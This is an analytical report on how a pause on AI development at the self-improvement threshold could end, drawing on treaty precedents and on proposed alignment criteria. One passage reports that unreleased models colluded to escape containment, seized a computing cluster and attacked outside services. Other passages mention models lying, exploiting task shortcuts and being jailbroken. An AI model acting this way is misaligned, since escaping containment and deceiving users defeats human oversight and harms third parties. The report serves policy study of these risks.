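# Conditions for resuming AI progress after a pause at the self-improvement threshold

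## What a pause at the self-improvement threshold is, and where proposals stand

A pause at the self-improvement threshold is a proposed halt on raising AI capabilities, timed for the point at which AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems. The worry is that each model could then help build the next, and progress could outrun people's ability to check what they are building. As of December 2026, no law, treaty or agreement among companies imposes a general pause anywhere. But executives and employees of the leading AI companies discuss the idea publicly, and more than a thousand of those employees have asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down. Most of the discussion is about when to stop, and less has been worked out about how a halt would end. This is a problem because a halt without a workable ending may become permanent, collapse, or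 never win enough support to begin.

### The loop

Building a leading AI model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). In automated AI research, AI systems do this work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a small example. Anthropic gives each new model it releases a program for training a small AI model. The new model must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of tests. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

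Now suppose the code trains the model's successor, and the model also decides which experiments are worth running. The successor is more capable, so it takes over the job, does it better or faster, and trains a successor of its own. Recursive self-improvement is this loop, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one.

The 52-fold figure does not measure how fast that larger loop would run. Anthropic warns that the number depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and choosing goals is the part of research where humans have kept an edge. To measure that edge, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a mistake, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the AI or the human had proposed the better next step. The best model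 of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. These rates do not show that the models are near parity with researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

The self-improvement loop is partly closed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but could become able to do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same article cites a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

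Forecasts differ on how much faster AI progress would be if the self-improvement loop were fully closed. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), expects that, at minimum, a jump in capability that recently took three to six months would take a day. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, expect a dramatic acceleration to become more likely as companies approach full automation, but say that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to research effort could hold progress to about its current rate. Anthropic has already hit one bottleneck, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

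The self-improvement threshold is the level of automated AI research at which the loop of AI systems improving AI systems could become too fast for humans to oversee. Nobody knows where it is. It depends on how fast the models improve and how fast people can check them, so better monitoring would raise the threshold even if the models stayed the same. This matters for ending any pause, because the pause could do some good even if nobody learned how to slow the loop itself.

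The checkers are mostly looking for alignment, which means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Misalignment is a nuisance in a chatbot, but a system that builds its own successor could pass it on. Anthropic's essay raises the possibility that today's rare lapses would compound over the generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The concern gained some support in July 2026 when, according to Fist and Khan, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of the closed environment meant to contain them, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

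To show that a system is safe despite such risks, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Mowshowitz compares several ways to slow AI development and is most interested in requiring safety cases, while granting that this is harder to implement than the alternatives.

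### Pause, slowdown, compute cap, waiting period

Public debate tends to conflate several different restrictions. In an August 2026 letter to three AI companies, Senator Bernie Sanders said their scientists had called for "a pause button", but they had asked for tools to pace development, which most of them understood as something milder. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

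The distinction between a pause and a slowdown matters here because they end differently. A pause is a halt on raising capabilities past a set level. It ends when somebody decides to end it or when a set date arrives, and because progress has been at zero until then, at least officially, ending it has large consequences. A slowdown only lowers the speed of progress, so it can end gradually, and people may disagree about whether it is still going on. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the employees' letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, which would hardly look like a restriction to someone outside the industry.

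A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may use for training or for AI research. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training does not stop progress even when it is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models. A government that wanted a true pause would therefore have to keep lowering the cap. Ending a cap is mechanically simple because the parties only have to raise it, and a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

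Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for whatever must hold before the limit goes up. This report uses the more general term "resumption condition". A termination condition is a resumption condition that ends the whole agreement, not just one phase.

A waiting period is a fixed time after a model is trained during which its developer may not use it to improve later models. It ends automatically, without anyone having to prove anything, and restarts with each new model. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period in November 2026, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Of the four restrictions, it is the only one that is trivial to exit, but it expires whether or not anyone has used the time to find out if the model is safe.

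### From "stop for six months" to "be able to slow down"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the best-known early call for a pause. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted the stop to be verifiable, without explaining how, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the request covered only the largest models, not other AI research. Looking back in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

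In October 2025 the same institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no time limit. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task) until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. He described it in Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which would make the condition for lifting the prohibition the whole content of the proposal.

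The 2026 calls came largely from inside the industry and focused on automated AI research. On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The reception was mixed. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible" and said he did not think the call was genuine. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

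Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His follow-up of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), added an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement, but still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

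Some people still demand an immediate stop. Sanders did so in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and at about the same time the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that, even without coordination, nobody at a leading lab could rationally be doing capabilities research. The frontier went quiet for a few weeks that month. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in a motor race but noted that no formal agreement lay behind it. Anthropic's delay and its waiting period have the same weakness, since they are voluntary steps that one company took and can reverse.

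### The missing exit

Finke's paper, written for a workshop in July 2026, is one of the few that focus on the end of an agreement. Finke writes that most proposals to limit AI development envision an end, but that the mechanism for weakening or ending the restrictions "has received little attention" because early work naturally focused on the restrictions themselves. Finke also looked at eight earlier cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that named particular criteria for declaring the whole treaty finished. Some had expiry dates, but their drafters had mostly provided for states that want to leave early, which is a different problem from recognizing that the danger has passed.

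The calls for a pause support Finke's claim. The 2023 letter set a duration and, beyond that, expressed only the hope that developers would be confident of good effects and manageable risks before building anything stronger. The 2025 statement named two conditions but not who would judge whether they were met. Anthropic came closest to recognizing the problem. It wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of the three. The employees' letter is a request for tools, so perhaps it should not be expected to specify how a pause would end.

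Company promises follow the same pattern. Sanders quoted several back to the companies that made them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its scaling outstripped its safety procedures, and Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not mitigate. OpenAI's promise did include a condition for ending the pause, strong safeguards, but that condition depends entirely on what counts as "strong". The six-week delay of November is a smaller example. Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, and Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

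The lopsidedness is partly due to neglect, but conditions for resuming are also harder to agree on than triggers for stopping. A trigger can be a number, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, and a single alarming incident may be enough to justify stopping. To resume, people must agree that nothing bad will happen with systems that do not exist yet. Finke notes that progress in research and in society's resilience is hard to determine unambiguously, so the parties can often argue for years about a condition that tracks the real risk.

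A plan for ending the pause must specify what developers have to show before they resume, who decides whether they have shown it, and whether restrictions lift all at once or in stages, with a chance to stop again. The hardest question is what should happen if developers never produce the required evidence, because a rule that extends the pause and a rule that lets it lapse would both settle the matter without that evidence.

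## The forms a rule for resuming can take

Every rule for ending a pause has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts. Some rules lapse by default, so the restriction ends on a set date unless enough parties agree to extend it. Others persist by default, so the restriction stays until someone proves that a condition has been met, wins a vote or withdraws. The commercial whaling moratorium works this way and still holds after four decades. The default matters most when the parties are deadlocked, which is likely if the evidence is ambiguous. A party that wants to resume then only has to refuse an extension if the rule lapses, but if the rule persists, a party that wants to stay paused can keep the restriction in place by remaining unconvinced.

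Finke sorts the possible rules into seven forms. A treaty can combine them, and most of the treaties below do.

### No exit clause

Some people think that certain levels of AI should never exist. An agreement based on that view needs no exit clause, but international law still provides ways to end or leave it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, a state may not withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were essential to its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks a state would most likely make this plea after a country outside the agreement gained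 a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

The pause continues by default, and any one party that is satisfied with it can prolong it for everyone. Resuming doesn't depend on a test, so there is none to cheat on. A state that wants to leave has to exaggerate a change in circumstances or secretly break the agreement.

States rarely write treaties with no provision for suspending, leaving or ending them. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) analyzes a sample of agreements in which 70% have withdrawal provisions and only 13, about 6%, have no escape clause, withdrawal provision or time limit. Finke gives the United Nations Charter as an example of a treaty with no termination condition.

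*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty of unlimited duration that lets states withdraw but does not let them resume work on superintelligence. Withdrawal takes 12 months, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterwards. After it leaves, it still faces the treaty's enforcement measures if credible evidence suggests that it is working on superintelligence.

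### A fixed date

A time limit is the simplest form. The restriction lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it, as with a sunset clause in legislation, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But reaching the date doesn't show that the danger has lessened. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the pause buying chips and saving up research ideas, and this overhang could produce a jump in capability as soon as the pause ends. Finke notes that the parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists on all sides would also know when to apply pressure.

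Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow has relied heavily on fixed dates. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, ran for 15 years, and the parties could renew it for any number of five-year periods if they all agreed. It expired on December 5, 2009, according to NTI's *START I*, and its replacement, New START, entered into force 14 months later. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed on that extension on February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

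The extension kept New START in force for five more years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but did not withdraw (The Moscow Times, 2026). In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides observe the central limits for another year after expiry. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without anyone having judged that its limits were no longer needed. The treaty allowed only one extension, so even two willing governments would have needed a new treaty or voluntary limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations on a replacement should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*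 (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, used a date differently. Article X, reproduced in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect. There, a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not let it lapse. In May 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely. This clause is a useful model for drafters who want to force a review without letting a deadlock end the restriction.

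### Withdrawal after extraordinary events

Arms control treaties usually also let a single state withdraw, after giving notice, if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. If no state withdraws, the treaty continues.

The wording goes back to the talks on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, who both helped negotiate the later treaty, describe how it came about. The American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving, including tests by a country outside the treaty, and let a departing state call a conference to assess the situation. The country they had in mind was China. The US Senate might not have ratified the treaty without a way to respond to Chinese tests.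 But Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no hint that the treaty anticipated China's actions, so the negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" and dropped the conference. The NPT added a duty to explain the events to the UN Security Council, with three months' notice. (Finke's appendix gives six months, which is wrong.)

A withdrawal clause lets the state that wants to leave judge whether withdrawal is justified. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet missile defenses indefinitely, but either party could withdraw with six months' notice. The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001. In its note to Russia, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it cited other states and non-state groups that were acquiring or seeking weapons of mass destruction,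 and states that were developing ballistic missiles. It did not accuse Russia of anything and described their relationship as cooperative.

When Russia's parliament ratified START II, another arms reduction treaty, it declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would count as an extraordinary event, as Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows. The American withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). Naming the events in advance makes the withdrawal clause less vague, but it can also lead one withdrawal to set off another.

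North Korea showed how a state can exploit the treaty's withdrawal clause. In 1993, inspectors concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported and asked to look at additional sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal. It allowed no inspections during the notice period, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later it announced that it was leaving after all and had only one day of notice left to give. In 1993 it had cited a US–South Korean military exercise, of a kind held many times before, and the alleged bias of the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither reason met the treaty's standard. The Security Council took no action to stop the withdrawal, largely because China preferred negotiation.

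A government hiding a training run from inspectors could withdraw from an AI pause, but drafters can make withdrawal harder. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for instance, requires 12 months' notice and keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is party to an armed conflict, though no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Iranian lawmakers were debating in November whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

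### Exits tied to evidence

An agreement could tie resumption to progress in preparedness, Finke's term for everything that reduces the risk from AI, from safety research to society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The pause would continue until somebody found that preparedness had caught up. By contrast, a set date would end the pause whatever the risk was at the time, and a withdrawal clause depends on one government's opinion of the risk.

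Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide whether to resume. They might ask it whether ending the agreement would substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years. That question covers every relevant risk, but it leaves the experts to decide how cautious to be and how to weigh a small chance of extinction against harms such as lasting unemployment. Governments may not want to delegate those judgments. They could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved each problem on an agreed list, but the list might miss the real danger.

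Companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy the literal terms of the condition, and opponents of AI could work equally hard to keep the pause after it had stopped being useful. Finke gives an example of how a condition could be met too easily. Researchers paid testers to look for inputs that would make a protected AI system produce harmful output. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that required a few thousand hours of testing would have accepted the system.

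Another possible condition is the absence of incidents. Today's AI systems would probably remain in use during a pause, so the parties could track the harm these systems cause and lift the restriction after a period with few or no incidents. This is the only evidence-based condition that is met if nothing happens. It would give companies that want to resume a reason to hide accidents, and groups that want the pause to continue a reason to cause them. A threshold would also be hard to set. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a requirement of zero would probably never be met. Even a good record with restricted systems is weak evidence about the more capable systems that would follow.

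The last condition in this group is the creation of a joint global project. Restrictions would loosen for a single internationally supervised developer, while everyone else stayed under the original limits. Scher and colleagues include such a project among their conditions for ending the agreement. The project would remove the competitive pressure that leads companies to neglect safety, but it would still need its own rule for when to build the next system. Finke doubts that many states would want to create an institution that might become powerful relative to any one of them. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could prolong the pause by staying out, or demand major concessions for joining.

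### Conditions written later

If nobody can specify the right condition today, the parties can agree to write it later. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members did not yet know which restrictions they needed, so they committed mainly to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. The convention lets a state leave after four years, with one year's notice, but none has.

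Finke would reverse the order, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion. The restrictions would start immediately, and the parties would leave only the conditions for lifting them until later. The ozone treaties are therefore an imperfect precedent. They show that countries can agree on restrictions after a period of research, when the danger looks clearer, but under Finke's plan countries would have to agree on how to lift restrictions that are already costing them money.

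Three moratoria in biology are closer to this plan, although Finke does not discuss them.

The first concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists assemble from the DNA of different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. Researchers were to resume only once they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could proceed under containment matched to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

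Nobody had shown by then that the experiments were safe. In the best-known attempt to measure the hazard directly, not published until 1979, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria. The scientists had met the second half of Berg's condition by using laboratory precautions and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. For the first half, they had mostly guessed at the hazard. Their guesses turned out to be too pessimistic, and NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

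The second moratorium was set to last 60 days. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a halt to work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals, after two laboratories had produced strains that spread among ferrets. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules. The reviews were unfinished when the 60 days ended, and the researchers kept the halt in place for about a year. In January 2013 they ended it themselves, in a letter arguing that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They said that scientists should not resume in countries where the government had yet to decide on its conditions, including the United States, which published a review framework for funding the following month.

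In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies, here meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. This time, funding would resume once the government adopted a new policy. A contractor wrote a risk and benefit analysis of about a thousand pages, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review especially risky proposals before funding, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The analysis mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate absolute risks reliably. Here too, it did not establish that the experiments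 were safe. In May 2025 another administration again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

All three moratoria ended without proof of safety, once there was a written procedure for doing the research under supervision. If an AI pause followed the same course, it would end when regulators had adopted a licensing scheme they found acceptable, whatever the state of alignment research. That may be reasonable when researchers can contain what they study, as a laboratory can with a dangerous virus, but it is less reassuring for AI systems that might escape containment.

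The biologists also had an easier problem. Each halt covered a narrow class of experiments while the rest of the field carried on, and public funders could enforce the later rules by withholding grants. Even so, writing the conditions took about two years for the first halt, one year for the second and three years for the third. The 60-day halt shows the risk of setting a short deadline. It lasted past its end date because the researchers involved were few and chose to keep it, which companies with billions of dollars at stake might not do.

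### Four tests and a ranking

Finke judges the seven forms by four tests. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell unambiguously that the condition holds, using evidence they all trust. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a government keeps to change its mind. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

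The tests conflict, since a date is easy to verify but inaccurate, while a judgment about the state of safety research tends to be accurate but hard to verify. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments regard AI risk roughly as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that greatly fears AI will accept intrusive and unfamiliar arrangements, as governments did when they admitted nuclear inspectors, so the last three tests matter less to it. A government that expects large economic gains will want the pause to end as soon as it safely can, which also favors accuracy. If governments are less worried than Finke assumes, sovereignty and verifiability become more important, and the ranking may change.

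The table gives Finke's ratings, along with the default for each form.

| Form | If nobody acts | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | Persists | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Lapses | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Persists | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | Persists | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
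| Conditions specified later | Depends on the first stage | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Absence of incidents | Lifts after a quiet period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint global project | Persists | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, while acknowledging that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm. He rates its accuracy as medium, but thinks it far from clear that a period without incidents under restrictions is sufficient evidence of safety without them. For an agreement with no exit clause, the table rates precedent as medium, but the body of the paper calls it low. The ratings are best read as one informed person's rough judgments, so small differences between them should carry little weight.

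A rule based on progress in preparedness is the only form with high accuracy, and it does at least moderately well on the next two tests. It should therefore be the best option by Finke's own ranking, but nobody can yet say what would count as sufficient progress.

### Finke's recommendation

Finke therefore combines four of the forms. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up a new organization to propose the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted them, the agreement would move to its next phase, in which the limit on computing power could rise once the conditions were met. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could withdraw at any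 time because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke wants governments to decide on the organization's proposals because some governments will be more worried about AI than others, and requiring them all to agree guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity looks unlikely, a designated subset of the parties could have the power to approve the move to the next phase.

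My main worry about a plan like this would be its default, and a skeptical negotiator should share it.

If the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the agreement ends after five years. A government that wants to resume can therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. The plan prioritizes accuracy, but in a deadlock it falls back on a fixed date, which Finke rates low on accuracy. A clause like the NPT's conference clause would prevent this, because a majority would choose the length of the extension and no minority could force the agreement to lapse. But governments would give up some sovereignty, and Finke warns that those with too little of it are more likely to break the agreement, particularly if no one can remotely disable their chips.

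Five years may also be too short, and Finke does not explain how the figure was derived. The gain-of-function policy took three years, even though it involved only one government and covered a small field. Finke's organization would first have to be created, and would then need China and the NATO countries to agree on a much broader subject.

### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data center to house them. The members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data center took around four, and Finke uses the shorter figure. Four months would be fairly short by the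 standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed in 2010.

The history of the withdrawal clause supports the scenario. Fear of China, an outsider, shaped the original wording in 1963, and the United States cited outsiders when it left the ABM Treaty. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, and points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922. That treaty had no early exit, but any party could end it for everyone from the end of 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan did so as soon as it could.

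Let *B* be the number of months the outsider needs to build, *D* the number of months before the members notice, and *N* the notice period in months. A member that gives notice as soon as it detects the construction may start training after *D* + *N* months, and the outsider can start after *B*. For the member to start no later than the outsider, *N* must be at most *B* − *D*. If *B* is four, a four-month notice period works only if the members notice on the first day of construction, but if *B* is 12, they can take eight months to notice. Members would probably have better algorithms than the outsider and could start somewhat later without falling behind, so this limit is probably stricter than it needs to be. Reliable monitoring of chips would help more, because members who learned of a planned purchase could give notice before construction began.

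Construction time may be the wrong measure at the self-improvement threshold. It makes sense if the danger is one large training run in a new building, but AI systems that do AI research can improve their successors on existing computers. A country that stole an advanced model could start without building anything, so four months' notice might be far too long.

Finke's scenario has a member responding to an outsider, but four months might be too short if the member leaving were the United States or China, with its data centers already running. The others would have only that long to talk it out of leaving or prepare to follow. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the usual argument for long notice periods, that they make sudden opportunistic exits less likely. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months and would use them to make sure that the departing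 state could not build dangerous AI. A single notice period is poorly suited to both allowing a quick response to an outside threat and guarding against other exits. The agreement could set a short period for a verified outside threat and a long one for every other reason, but somebody would have to verify the threat, and the standard clause leaves that decision to the state that wants to leave.

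## What the proposals would require to be shown about alignment

The best-known resumption condition is in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence before two conditions are met: a scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and buy-in from the public (quoted in Hardin). The statement includes little about what evidence an assessor should look for.

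People who ask whether AI is safe may have any of three decisions in mind: whether to run the present model for customers, whether to let it do AI research, and whether to develop superintelligence. Each decision needs different evidence. When a model serves customers, people can notice and fix many of its failures, and filters around the model can catch some of the harm. When it does AI research, it could pass a flaw on to successors that are harder to check. Developers may have no chance to fix anything once superintelligence exists, so they would need the evidence beforehand. A pause at the self-improvement threshold is mainly about AI research, but most of the proposed criteria concern the other two decisions.

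### Consensus, and among whom

The signatories do not define consensus, and the definition could decide whether their condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task. On that assumption, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. The field was therefore far from consensus in 2023 if the term means that nearly all researchers think the risk is small, but it had already reached consensus if a majority putting the risk below 10% is enough, even though no one knew how to align a superintelligence.

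It also matters whom the assessor asks. People who build AI systems know them best but have money at stake, and many alignment researchers chose their field because they were already worried. An agreement between the United States and China would need a consensus that holds in both countries. Finke suggests surveying experts in both about the main risks and the most promising ways to address them. He expects that a survey today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. That may be right, although a pause would halt the development of new systems that might make the risks apparent.

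The signatories read the condition differently. Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. Stuart Russell speaks of "adequate safety measures". Under Russell's wording, a regulator could approve a system that carries a small, tolerable risk, as regulators do with aircraft. Bengio's wording allows no such risk, and meeting it would take something close to a mathematical proof.

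Public buy-in is easier to measure, since pollsters can ask people about it. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside the statement, 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Many people would apparently defer to scientists, in which case meeting the first condition would largely meet the second. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone who had not endorsed the status quo. Companies that wanted to resume could exaggerate a poll just as much in the other direction. The condition also doesn't specify which public has to agree.

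A pause can also end without any evidence about alignment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once and cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. Ending it would require a fully staffed department and a set of rules, which is roughly how the moratoria in biology ended. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department could demand evidence of alignment before granting one. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so some present models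 may already qualify.

### The conditions in the MIRI draft

Scher and three colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. In the 2026 version, they present it as what the prohibition in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice, so their conditions are a more specific reading of "consensus".

They would consider lifting restrictions once four things are in place:

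- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

Governments could add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and other problems. Scher and colleagues say only that the conditions "may include" these items, and they leave the details open. Finke, however, describes the global project as a necessary condition.

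The track record is the most useful addition, because an assessor can check a record more easily than an opinion. The assessor would want to see that researchers had named problems in advance and found solutions that kept working on later models. A natural minimum would be solving the problems that Scher and colleagues consider far easier than aligning a superintelligence, but that developers had still not solved in 2025. Users could get models to produce forbidden output with carefully written inputs (jailbreaks). Models also exploited unintended shortcuts to complete their tasks and lied to users.

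But the record would come from relatively weak systems. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could still study existing larger models, but they could not train new ones. Scher and colleagues also argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker models would not show whether those problems had been solved. This may be why they also want a consensus about methods for superintelligence specifically, but experts would have to base it largely on theory. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

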